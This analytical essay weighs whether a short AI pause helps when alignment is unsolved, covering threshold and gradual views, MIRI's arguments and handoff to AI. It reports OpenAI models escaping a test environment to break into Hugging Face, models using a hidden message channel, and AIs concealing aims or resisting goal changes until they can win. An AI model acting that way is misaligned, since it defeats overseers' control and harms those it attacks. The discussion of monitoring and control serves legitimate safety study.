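# Whether an AI pause too short to solve alignment is worth having

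## What the question asks

Alignment means making an artificial intelligence (AI) system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, even where they cannot check its work. Developers train a modern system on data and feedback, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and then test the result. In July 2026, a Google DeepMind researcher who signs as Xerxes wrote that people can test whether an AI behaves well, but not yet whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the comment in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026).

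That same month the public learned of such a failure. OpenAI, a leading AI developer, was testing its models' skill at cyberattacks when the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* (2026) reports OpenAI's explanation that the models were fixed on solving the test and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. The damage was small. Takeover risk is the probability that far more capable AI with the same fault, misalignment, permanently takes control from humans.

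A pause is an enforced halt or marked slowdown in making AI more capable, during which safety research continues so that alignment can catch up. Nobody knows how much work alignment still needs, so a pause of any given length may end before that work is finished. The question is whether such a pause would still be worth having.

### Required, available and added time

The question can be stated precisely using three amounts of research time. The required time, T, is how much people need before they can build very capable AI safely. The available time, b, is how much they would get before dangerous AI arrives if nobody paused. The added time, d, is how much more a pause would give them. All three are measured in research-years. A research-year is the alignment progress that researchers make in one calendar year at today's pace, so if better tools doubled their speed, they would complete two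 research-years in one calendar year.

Suppose alignment takes T research-years, b are available before dangerous AI arrives, and a pause adds d more. If b is at least T, alignment is solved in time anyway and a pause only adds delay. If b is less than T but b + d is at least T, alignment is solved in time only with the pause. The dispute is about the remaining case, b + d < T. For example, if alignment takes ten research-years, three are available, and a pause adds one, dangerous AI arrives with four of the ten years of work done. The question is what benefit, if any, comes from the fourth year.

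d depends on when a pause happens as well as how long it lasts. A commenter whom Mowshowitz identifies only as Nick used to think that stopping for a year at GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, would have changed nothing. He has since seen how much AI agents speed up the best alignment researchers he knows, and he now thinks that six extra months might decide how things go. On his account, researchers can do far more alignment work in six months now than they could in 2019.

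We assume throughout that the pause holds for its full length. This sets aside much of what opponents said in 2023, when Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate on pausing AI. According to the blogger Scott Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (2023), Nora Belrose expected illegal laboratories, loopholes, and the least careful researchers moving to countries outside the pause. Other objections apply even if the pause holds. Chips keep improving during a pause, so developers might make one giant jump on the day it ends instead of moving in steps that researchers could study. The debaters called this a compute overhang. Belrose also feared that governments would make safety research wait for official approval, which would shrink d even if nobody broke the pause.

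### Three claims that people run together

On the gradual view, each added month of safety work lowers takeover risk somewhat, and T is the point at which the risk has fallen to a level people accept, perhaps 1%. If T is ten research-years, developers who reach dangerous AI after four run less risk than they would have after three.

One can deny this and still want the extra year. Suppose alignment research prevents a takeover only once it passes a fixed threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold lies. Someone might think it equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and twenty research-years, with three years available without a pause and a fourth added by one. On those assumptions, there is a 15% chance that alignment would be ready without the pause, an 80% chance that it would be unfinished even with the pause, and a 5% chance that the added year would be enough to finish it.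 A person might well accept a year's delay for a 5% chance of averting a catastrophe.

So people with either belief can support the same pause, and it is hard to tell which belief someone holds from a conversation about whether to slow down. If risk falls gradually, the added year helps a little however hard alignment turns out to be. If there is a hidden threshold, the added year is enough to cross it in one case out of twenty and does nothing in the rest. The 5% then describes the decision-maker's uncertainty, not a partial success that anyone could observe.

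They also respond differently to new evidence. If a discovery showed that T is at least ten, the believer in a hidden threshold would see no benefit in a pause that raises the total from three research-years to four, but might find one that raises it from three to eleven more attractive than before. The believer in gradual risk might raise every estimate of danger and still count the fourth year as a gain.

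The threshold view holds that a pause lowers the risk only if it lasts until alignment is solved. If the threshold is fixed, this will be true in hindsight. But the view is a reason to turn down a short pause today only if we also assume that T almost certainly exceeds b + d.

Public statements seldom show whether the speaker thinks each bit of extra time for alignment reduces the risk, or that the risk falls only once the work passes a threshold. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that slowing down for "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong, if developers spent the time on alignment. This claim fits the first view if the risk falls steeply with time, and the second if he expects the threshold to be close. The sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier,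 Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), leans towards the first view. It rejects the picture of AI as a throw of cosmic dice with fixed odds and says that the right choices can make the risks very small, though never zero.

A third claim is about how good the outcome would be, while the other two are about how likely a takeover is. It holds that a partly aligned AI might produce a partly good future. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gives odds that allow for a partly good future in a comment Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026). Thomas puts about 40% on an outcome roughly as bad as human extinction or worse, and another 30% on a future that contains some good things but less than 5% of the value of a truly great one. He calls the numbers very approximate, and he does not say that partial alignment would cause the second outcome.

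A short pause could improve the future without changing the risk of AI takeover, if partial alignment leads an AI that takes control to preserve more of what people care about. Research during the pause might instead make takeover less likely, while any takeover that still happened would remain a total loss. Someone who says that imperfect alignment "is better than nothing" could mean either of these, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

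### What a pause has to beat

A pause should be judged against the takeover risk that would remain if researchers had only the b years they would get without a pause, not against zero risk, which no pause on offer promises. A pause cannot reduce risk by more than that baseline. In remarks that Mowshowitz reprints, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group, describes experts as divided between those who see a 2–20% chance that AI destroys civilisation and those who put it above 90%. For someone who puts the risk at 2%, even a very long pause can reduce it by at most two percentage points. Someone who puts it above 90% has far more to gain in principle, but may still expect almost none of that gain from a six-month pause.

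A pause would also delay AI's benefits. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If he is right, people will die in every year of delay who would otherwise have lived. Thomas cares about these benefits but considers them secondary when the danger is so high, partly because few actions would do more than delay them temporarily.

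During a very long delay, civilisation could also collapse from causes other than AI. In 2023, Alexander guessed that AI had about a 20% chance of destroying the world. He also guessed that a civilisation that never gets AI has a more than 50% chance of being dead or sliding into collapse within a century, with engineered pathogens the most likely cause. He concluded that short, carefully designed pauses could help a great deal while adding little to the other dangers. Even if his figures are wrong, a brief pause has smaller downsides than a long one, so it needs to improve safety less to be worth having.

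### From six months to a few decades

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Thousands of people signed it. By Alexander's account, almost none of them specifically wanted a six-month pause, and the organisers of the debate later that year could not find one participant to defend that length. The letter was a compromise, and people signed it to support one or another of the positions it fell between. Most expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next large training run anyway.

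Some debaters would have paused just before dangerous AI became possible, because alignment research goes better with advanced models to experiment on. The pause would last as long as the leading country could stay ahead of its rivals, regardless of T. If the West were two years ahead of China, for example, the pause would last a little under two years.

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* does not specify a length for a pause. Its more than 1,200 signatories all worked at companies that build the most capable AI. They worried that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing that process, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

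People can ask for the means to slow down without taking a view about T, and people with very different views signed the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that humanity has to coordinate a slowdown to survive. Danny Sawyer of Google, according to The Decoder, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction. Dean Ball of OpenAI had in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate of progress still much faster than today's, which would add research time if progress would otherwise be even faster. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, interpreted the letter as a request for the means to slow down in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), where it defined pacing as control over when AIs above a specified capability level appear in a given jurisdiction.

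Amodei published his own proposal two months later. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared it to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because the Hugging Face attack suggested to him that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside each company, companies in democratic countries to agree on standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments to seek agreement with authoritarian ones. None of these measures would halt training. He hopes they would create a delay of a year or two, but he did not propose that a law set its length.

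Amodei made more specific proposals in the second essay, on 30 November 2026. He suggested a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to develop an even more capable one (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Anthropic adopted a 14-day version for itself (Michael Parekh, *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, 2026). The wait recurs with each generation of models, so four waits of 60 to 90 days would total eight to twelve months. They would delay dangerous AI by less than that, because developers could keep improving their systems by other means while they waited. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, judged the waiting periods too short to stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

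On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared safety standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026). They also wrote about limits on how capable superintelligence, or AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities, becomes relative to people. Unlike a waiting period, a limit on capability has no fixed duration.

Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits of AI are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz wishes Amodei would say whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. The worry about authoritarian states would no longer apply to such a pause, and the remaining disagreement would be about how much is lost by waiting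 and how hard alignment is.

A bill introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026 would go much further. It would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. The pause would have an exit condition, meaning a requirement that must be met before it ends, instead of an end date. But that requirement is legal, and Congress could meet it long before anyone had solved alignment.

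MIRI favors a halt of decades, the longest in the range, because its researchers think alignment is nowhere near solved. Rob Bensinger of MIRI defended a total stop in the 2023 debate. Alexander could imagine a stop delaying advanced AI by "a few decades", until better chips and more efficient training methods let people build it on a laptop.

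## The case that only a long enough pause helps

When the Future of Life Institute published a letter in March 2023 asking for a six-month pause, MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign it. He wrote in TIME that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little to solve it (*Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, 2023). He and Nate Soares later expanded the case into a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and their colleagues at MIRI drafted an international treaty to halt AI development.

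The argument that a short pause cannot help needs four premises:

1. The first AI able to take over must already be aligned, because nobody could correct the failure afterwards.
2. Methods that work on weaker systems may fail on that one.
3. A superintelligence that is almost aligned still kills everyone.
4. The understanding that people need in order to align it will take decades to acquire.

If all four are true, a pause of six months or two years seems to end in the same catastrophe, only later.

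### One attempt

When engineers lose a rocket, they can usually find the fault and build another. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky argued that people could not do this after losing to a superintelligence, because they would all be dead. In the book, he and Soares divide AI development into two periods. In the earlier one, AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals. In the later one, it would succeed if it tried, so it must never try. Developers can run as many tests as they like in the earlier period, but those tests can't show how an AI will behave once it could succeed.

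Some critics deny that AI will become able to take over at a single moment. A takeover would require skill in cyberattacks, biological weapons and probably much else, and AI is likely to acquire these skills at different times. By then many AIs may be at work, and they might restrain one another. Alex Amadori rejects this hope in *The Three Filters* (2026). He works at ControlAI, which campaigns for an international agreement not to build superintelligence, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He argues that an advantage in AI compounds, so one competitor's lead eventually becomes wide enough to end the contest. If the AIs instead avoided conflict by making deals with one another, they would already be running much of the world, and people would have needed to align them before that.

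Others accept that the crossing will come but think people could still correct the AI during it. *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*, an outsider's attempt to explain why MIRI is so pessimistic, suggests this could work if the AI follows instructions. Developers would train it to do as they ask, including shutting down, and then fix its faults as it grew more capable. They would not have to specify what all of humanity wants for all time.

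Yudkowsky doubts that this would last. He argues that a superintelligence can't achieve anything difficult unless it cares about how the future turns out, and that caring about the future gives it a reason to resist anyone who wants to change its goals. The usual answer is that an AI could care about both the future and obeying. The outsider finds that answer plausible but worries that this mixture might not stay stable in a system that learns and modifies itself.

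Few people in this debate deny that a capable enough AI could defeat everyone if it tried. The dispute is about whether developers would still have a working off switch when an AI became that capable.

### Whether tests on weaker systems carry over

If developers get only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence, they have to prepare by practising on systems that cannot take over. In MIRI's 2026 draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that this will be enough. Developers still cannot stop users from talking models into producing forbidden material, or models from cheating on tasks in ways that score well. Scher and colleagues regard these problems as far easier than aligning a superintelligence. They expect the hard problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could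 not recover from a failure.

Many alignment researchers who work on current models reply that nobody has to make the leap all at once. Companies release a series of models, each somewhat more capable than the last, so researchers only need their methods to carry over from one model to the next, and they can observe which methods stop working. If models were becoming more inclined to act covertly for their own ends, the harm they did would grow with each generation, and people would notice it well before it could kill everyone. The attack on Hugging Face is consistent with this, since people found out about it while the damage was still small.

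Models might become able to conceal their aims reliably at some capability level X, but able to take over only at a much higher level, Y. Researchers could then study misaligned models only below X, but their methods would have to work all the way up to Y. The models they catch may also differ in important ways from those that conceal their aims well. Around X, the number of detected failures would fall, and developers could conclude that their methods had started to work when the models had only become better at concealment. Increasing capability in small steps would not help between X and Y, because no step would produce a visible failure.

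This reply also has a weak point, because a model that is strong enough to hide but too weak to win gains nothing by waiting unless it cares whether some later model wins. If each generation has different aims, at least some models should take risks early and give themselves away. Researchers could train models with conflicting aims to make this more likely. The premise is much stronger if misaligned AIs of different generations would act as allies, which is a factual question.

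Speed is a second reason to doubt the small steps. MIRI expects systems with human-level abilities to lead quickly to superintelligence. The steps would still exist, but developers would have little time to study each one before taking the next. But this concern does not support the threshold view, because a pause of a few months at the right step would give developers more time and could help a great deal.

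*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) argues that the book's theory cannot be falsified. If a misaligned AI would behave well until it could win, then good behaviour in today's models cannot count against the theory. Defenders of the book answer that bad behaviour counts in its favour, and that they predicted some of it. For example, training a model on human approval rewards it for telling people what they like to hear, even when that is false. The theory has therefore made some successful predictions, but this doesn't settle what result would persuade its supporters that alignment was going well. They would presumably need to understand why a model behaves as it does, because a longer record of good behaviour would fit both an aligned model and a misaligned one that was waiting until it could win. Scher and colleagues point out that nobody has that understanding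 yet.

### How close is close enough

The third premise implies that four years of work on a ten-year job would be of no use, even though the developer has presumably learned something. An AI with enormous power could kill people without hating them, as a side effect of pursuing a goal that doesn't include human survival, much as builders destroy an anthill in their way. Amadori concludes that "any failure, even partial" would leave such an AI in charge.

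One objection is that current models are already close to being aligned. Earlier writers expected it to be very hard to explain human values to a machine, but in the 2023 debate on pausing AI, the researcher Matthew Barnett pointed out that GPT-4 could understand and act on most of the nuances of human morality about as well as an ordinary adult. If ordinary training can achieve this, a little more work might be enough to finish aligning them.

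Those who take MIRI's side distinguish knowing what people value from caring about it. They argue that a very capable AI would understand human morality whether or not it was aligned, because it would need to predict what people do. They also expect a superintelligence to differ so much from today's language models that success in aligning these models is weak evidence that a superintelligence can be aligned.

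Neither side has established how close to full alignment is close enough. *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us*, which is broadly sympathetic to MIRI's fears, reports little useful discussion of the question. Amadori himself allows that people might make just enough progress that a superintelligence does not kill them all, though he thinks they might still get a future they would find abhorrent. If that case is possible, partial progress can change the outcome. The claim that unfinished alignment work is useless depends on the premise that an almost aligned superintelligence would be fatal, and that premise needs more support than it has received.

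### Why decades

Yudkowsky bases his estimate on the history of the field. In a passage of the TIME article that the Latin Times quoted, he noted that more than 60 years had passed between the first work on AI and the systems of 2023. He wrote that solving safety, by which he meant only that the AI does not kill literally everyone, "could very reasonably take at least half that long", which is thirty years or more. The estimate relies on an analogy between two quite different problems, and he presents it as a reasonable possibility rather than a firm prediction.

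Scher and colleagues rely less on a forecast. They say that governments should prepare for a long halt in case researchers need one, because alignment is probably difficult and experts disagree widely about how difficult. This is a good reason to make a pause extendable, but not to believe that the work will take decades, since someone who thinks it will most likely take five years could accept the same argument.

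The main objection is that AI could do the research. Alignment might need thirty research-years, but AI systems working day and night might complete them in one or two calendar years, so a short pause would be long enough. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies were much more careful than they are now. They would not bet on it, because the first AI systems able to do such research may not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to use. People would also need either to have aligned those systems already or to get honest work from unaligned ones.

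Amadori adds that automating research with AI workers would improve capabilities faster than safety, because it is easier to measure whether a model has become more capable than whether it has become safer. He even says that all alignment work is capabilities work. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made models better behaved, but it increased their usefulness more. A reader replied that this does not hold for every method. For example, researchers can find the pattern inside a model that corresponds to unkindness and subtract it, but there is no pattern for intelligence that they could add.

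If Amadori were right, safety research done during a pause would bring dangerous AI closer, which would partly defeat the pause's purpose. An enforced pause would stop developers from using what they learned to build more capable models while it lasted, but they could do so afterward, which would reduce the added time d.

Yudkowsky and Soares hope that human researchers with enhanced intelligence will solve alignment before anyone builds a superintelligence. If enhanced researchers worked five times as fast as today's, they could do thirty years of research in six, plus however long the enhancement took. Both sides expect faster researchers to shorten the wait, but they disagree about whether it is safer to trust AI systems that nobody fully understands or to wait for enhanced humans.

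### Insufficient or worthless

Even if we grant that there is only one attempt at alignment, that tests on weaker systems can't establish how it will go, and that narrowly failing is fatal, whether a particular short pause is worthless depends on the fourth premise. That premise, that solving alignment will take decades, is an estimate.

Someone who is 90% sure that alignment needs more than twenty research-years, and who spreads the remaining 10% evenly between zero and twenty, should think that going from three research-years to four raises the chance of success by half a percentage point. That gain is small enough that they could reasonably put most of their effort into getting a longer pause. But with about eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone by half a percentage point saves some 40 million lives in expectation. Yudkowsky has himself described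 the chance of success as an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at the bottom but still rises.

In his 2023 TIME article, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky wrote that a six-month moratorium "would be better than no moratorium" and called it "an improvement on the margin", though he declined to sign the letter calling for it. He objected to letting people believe that six months would fix the problem. He wanted the moratorium on large training runs to be "indefinite and worldwide".

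MIRI's treaty proposal is closer to the gradual view. Scher and colleagues write that a pause of about five years "might reduce risk substantially" compared with the current race, though it might not be enough. They advise world leaders to compare the risks and benefits of pauses of different lengths, which would be unnecessary if every pause shorter than T had the same value.

Amodei hopes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. In the AI Futures Project's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wrote that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He does not think people are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research. Yet he called Anthropic's 14-day waiting period "non-negligible" and said that a 60–90 day wait would help.

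The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was much harsher about the 14 days. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposed that six more generations of models separate us from the point of no return. Six waits of 14 days would then delay the catastrophe he expects by 84 days, but not prevent it. This is close to the pure threshold view. But he added that he would normally be grateful for three extra months of life, and that anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it. He objects because he thinks Anthropic has a better option, which is to stop.

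Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He says that slowing from 90 km/h to 50 will not avert the danger and that the driver needs to stop the car. Whether slowing helps depends on how thick the fog is. It may let the car stop in time if the driver can see even twenty metres ahead, but if the driver can see nothing, the car just goes over the edge a little later. Similarly, the disagreement over small steps is about whether a misaligned AI would give any warning that people could act on.

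Amadori of ControlAI uses the strongest language, calling a plan "completely useless" if it gives way to competitive pressure, and worse than useless if one counts the money and attention it absorbs. But he is criticizing plans that let the race continue, such as joining a careful company in the hope that it builds superintelligence first. In a race, each developer gains by cutting corners, so he expects any safety technique to arrive too late or go unused. A pause that everyone observes removes that pressure while it lasts, so his argument does not show that such a pause would be useless.

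One of Amadori's readers objected that a ban would also fail eventually, because some secret project would succeed. Amadori agreed that a ban would not solve the problem indefinitely, but said it would give people extra decades to work out what to do. He was therefore defending a pause that ends before anyone knows whether the problem has a solution.

These critics say that a short, enforced pause would probably not be enough, that something better is available, or that people might mistake it for a solution. None of them says it would achieve nothing. If people did mistake it for a solution, a short pause could do harm by using up the political will for a long one. But it could also help bring about a longer slowdown. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown.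 Even someone who thinks alignment needs thirty years could support a six-month pause for that purpose.

### Ending a pause with a test instead of a date

If a pause must outlast the alignment problem and nobody knows how long that will take, any end date chosen in advance is a guess. The natural remedy is to end the pause when a set condition is met. The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which tens of thousands of people signed, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and until the public strongly supports it. Only the first condition concerns safety, so the prohibition could continue after alignment was solved if the public still did not want superintelligence.

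Scher and colleagues suggest that the halt might end once a research field has solved alignment problems reliably for several years and there is agreement that its methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology cautiously. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power.

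An open-ended halt needs different rules from a short one. The draft treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. But better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of capability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need approval. This matters little over six months, but over decades it would make the limits ineffective, which is why Scher and colleagues would also restrict research on the algorithms themselves, a measure they say they dislike.

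A pause can have a condition for starting as well as for ending. In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a large AI company proposed that regulators let development continue until a model passed certain tests of dangerous ability, such as copying itself and operating without human help. Work on greater capabilities would then stop until the developer could show good evidence that the danger would not occur. By the time the pause began, researchers would have stronger models to study and the public would probably have more reason to support it.

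MIRI's researchers would accept using evidence to decide when to end a pause, but not waiting for evidence before starting one. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, so a test for it may come too late. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train the next one, which requires much more intrusive inspection.

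Barnett's objection applies to both proposals. He knew of no method for proving that a new AI system is safe, because the main worry is that an AI would hide its intentions even from people who examined it closely. Without a breakthrough in understanding models' internals, he did not expect such proof within six months and doubted it would come within decades or perhaps centuries. A pause that ends only on proof of safety would then amount to a ban. He also warned that temporary measures tend to stay in place. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy that became part of a plan to close all its nuclear plants. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end.

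The treaty's drafters ask for a record of success and a consensus rather than proof, so they avoid the strictest form of the objection. But their second premise still creates a problem for them. During the halt, researchers could practise only on systems too weak to take over. If success with weak systems is little evidence of success with strong ones, several years of it should not persuade anyone to end the halt. The record would have to show more than good behaviour. For example, researchers might use theory to predict how new training methods would change a model's aims, and repeatedly be right. That would be evidence of the understanding that the book argues is missing, though it would still not be a test on a system strong enough to take over.

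An exit condition can also end a pause too early or too late. Experts might agree that a method works and be wrong, or they might keep disagreeing about a method that does work. Their present estimates are so far apart that such disagreement could prolong the pause by many years. A fixed date carries the same two risks, and unless people are free to change it, they can't shorten or extend the pause in response to what they learn.

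Scher and colleagues also concede that the halt may end before its conditions are met. If world leaders came to believe that a secret project was close to building superintelligence, they might have to either let it finish or end the agreement and build their own. If they built their own, they would be resuming development with alignment still unsolved, and their chances of doing so safely would depend on how much they had learned during the halt.

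## The case that every month helps

The gradual view holds that even unfinished alignment work lowers the risk. It starts from the claim that a misaligned AI could take control in several ways, which do not all depend on the same failure. Researchers already know of measures that would each make some of these ways less likely. Developers have implemented many of them poorly or not at all, partly because they are short of time. More time would let them do more, so the risk would fall even if no one ever found a complete solution.

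Some failures can be fixed without a theory of alignment. OpenAI's models trained for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board, and according to *The Pacing of the Frontier* the company noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Finding and closing such a channel takes engineers and time. Training might also give an AI harmful aims that tests miss. Someone might tamper with its training data or steal the finished model. A company might see a clear warning but still release the model because a rival was about to release its own.

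### How much one closed route is worth

Suppose there are five independent routes to a takeover, each with a 10% chance of leading to one. The overall risk is then 41%. Closing one route lowers it to 34%, which is a large reduction given that the other four stay open.

Now suppose that each route has a 60% chance. The overall risk is 99%, and closing one route lowers it only to 97%. Closing a second, third and fourth would lower it to 94%, 84% and 60%, and closing the fifth would bring it to zero. If these numbers are right, closing a route helps little until most of the others are closed, so the risk looks almost as if it had a threshold. But each closure still lowers the risk a little and makes the next one more valuable.

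The philosopher William MacAskill, who criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, thinks the true situation is closer to the first case. He describes the risk of an AI takeover as high but not extremely high, for example 1% to 40%, and his own estimate is 1% to 10%. He recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" response, with many technical and political measures that each help a bit in expectation. He thinks many of these measures would be easy, and they include ways to slow the period in which AI speeds up its own development. He leans slightly against slowing AI today, so one can believe that safety work adds up and still want to save the delay for later.

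MacAskill asks how anyone can be so confident that all this work will fall short, even with AI's help, as to think that only a global moratorium would make a difference. One reader asked in reply why anyone should be confident that it will be enough. The same reader said that easy wins aren't wins if they don't keep people alive, and doubted that they would bring the risk below 50%. But someone who puts the risk at 99% and expects the measures to bring it down to 60% could share that doubt and still want them badly. MacAskill's argument depends on the measures reducing the risk, not on their being enough.

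### What the extra months would go on

Drake Thomas of Anthropic has listed what he would like to do if AI development were slower, and several of the items would help even if the AI were misaligned. He wants much more powerful control mechanisms, which monitor and restrict an AI on the assumption that it may be trying to cause harm. He also wants well-funded outside auditors with plenty of practice overseeing AI companies. Auditors get that practice by working through one model after another, so money alone can't supply it.

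Other items would help people understand what they are building. Thomas asks for far better interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and for a better science of how AI behaviour develops. He also wants people to investigate individual incidents in depth, sometimes with outside auditors. Partial success has some value here, since a method that reveals a third of hidden aims is worth having, provided its users know that it misses the rest.

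He adds governance mechanisms for superintelligence and better preparation against biological threats. That preparation would make biological weapons less useful to a misaligned AI, though it would not make any AI better aligned.

Two items on Thomas's list work differently from the rest. He would put a great deal of AI labour into ambitious attempts to find alignment methods that keep working as AI becomes more capable, such as those of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. Extra months of this work might yield very little unless they are enough for it to succeed. He would also put great effort into automating alignment research, which would make later months more productive. His list makes it plausible that there is useful work to do, but he doesn't estimate how much risk any of it would remove, so a month of it could be worth a lot or very little.

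A shortage of time can make a model less safe. In a procedure that Anthropic describes on its alignment blog, developers audit a model with many methods at once while they are still building it. If they see signs of misalignment, they look for the approximate cause, rewind part of the training and try again. They repeat this until the model appears well aligned or until they fail so often that they change their plans. Each rewind delays the release, so a company in a close race has time for only a few. During an enforced pause, it could rewind as often as it needed to.

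Lack of time is only part of the reason safety measures go undone, however. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to use AI safely when people cannot trust it, once thought misalignment would take deep new insights to solve. He now thinks a list of about 40 fairly easy measures would probably deal with most of the problem. But he has become much more pessimistic about how many of them AI companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

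Ratings by SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses how companies manage risk, suggest that companies' willingness to manage it better matters a good deal. The best company scores 35%, and one that adopted every best practice already in use somewhere in the industry would score 59%. Closing that gap requires no new research, so a pause would help mainly by changing what companies want to do with their staff and computers. That might happen, since they could not use either to build a more capable model during the pause, but they could also use the time to sell the models they already have.

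### Handing the rest of the work to AI

Many people who hold the gradual view think humans can aim lower than a safe superintelligence. They would align an AI just good enough to take over the research, and let it align its successors. This handoff happens when people entrust further safety research and AI development to AI systems they judge aligned.

In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes how this might work. After a handoff, AIs would do almost all the work of developing and aligning more capable AIs. They would also deal with threats from rival projects and make the strategic decisions, while people kept control over long-run questions such as how to govern the Earth. Greenblatt would hand over to AIs that are only about as capable as the best human experts. People can check such systems' work more easily, and he thinks they are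 less likely to be scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while pursuing other aims. They would still work much faster than a person, perhaps more than thirty times as fast.

This could greatly reduce the part of T that people have to complete themselves. Suppose that aligning a superintelligence takes 30 research-years, but aligning an AI that can do expert research takes only six. If three research-years are available and a pause adds one, people will have done four of the six they need, rather than four of 30, when dangerous AI arrives. A pause that added three would let them finish all six and hand the remaining work to the AIs. If research then went 30 times as fast, the AIs would finish the other 24 research-years in under ten months, though they would probably need longer because experiments take computing time as well as thought.

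Greenblatt doesn't think the first AIs would have to be perfectly aligned, because an AI that is aligned and wise enough would notice and correct some of its own faults, then build a slightly more trustworthy successor. He is fairly confident that a process like this is possible, but less sure how hard it is to make an AI good enough to start it. If the process starts well, he tentatively gives the AIs a better than 90% chance of managing the remaining risks with only a small or moderate lead, such as one month, over other threats. This estimate leaves out the chance that the process starts badly, which is what most of the dispute is about.

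Some critics think handoff hardly reduces the research people must do first. People would still have to distinguish good alignment research from research that only looks good when skimmed, and build the first AI so that its far more capable successors stayed aligned. The critics see these two tasks as the core of aligning a superintelligence, so they think the six research-years in the example should be much closer to thirty.

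*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) supports the critics on the first task. Developers can't safely test an advanced AI in situations where it could do serious harm, so researchers have to measure substitutes such as honesty. Someone must then decide whether the substitutes capture what matters and whether the research as a whole is thorough enough. There are no clear criteria for these judgements, and people make systematic errors in them. An AI trained on human approval could learn to produce safety assessments with the same errors.

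Greenblatt concedes much of this. His proposal assumes that other work has already ruled out scheming and anything else that would make the tests badly misleading. He expects that making an AI fit for handoff could be difficult even with excellent tests. He also worries that safety research may require an AI that can learn from as little data as a human expert does. Such an AI could apply that ability to far more data than any person sees in a lifetime, and might soon become much more capable than people. There might then be no safe, roughly human-level system to hand over to.

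More hopeful researchers reply that people can check some alignment research quite well. An experiment either works or fails, and a computer can verify a formal proof. AIs could start with this work, and people could use the results to supervise more conceptual research, which is harder to judge. People could also hand tasks over to AIs one at a time. If an AI were trustworthy in everything except strategy, for instance, people could keep making the strategic decisions until a later model was good enough.

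Greenblatt thinks that a rushed handoff may be the best option if nobody can get more time, but he says that it "poses huge risks" and that more time for safety work would be "highly preferable". He expects people to need at least a few months to work out how to do the handoff safely. Faster AIs would not shorten this much, because humans would still need time to understand and verify what the AIs have done. If people would otherwise have three months for this work, a three-month pause would double the time they have.

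### Greenblatt's five plans

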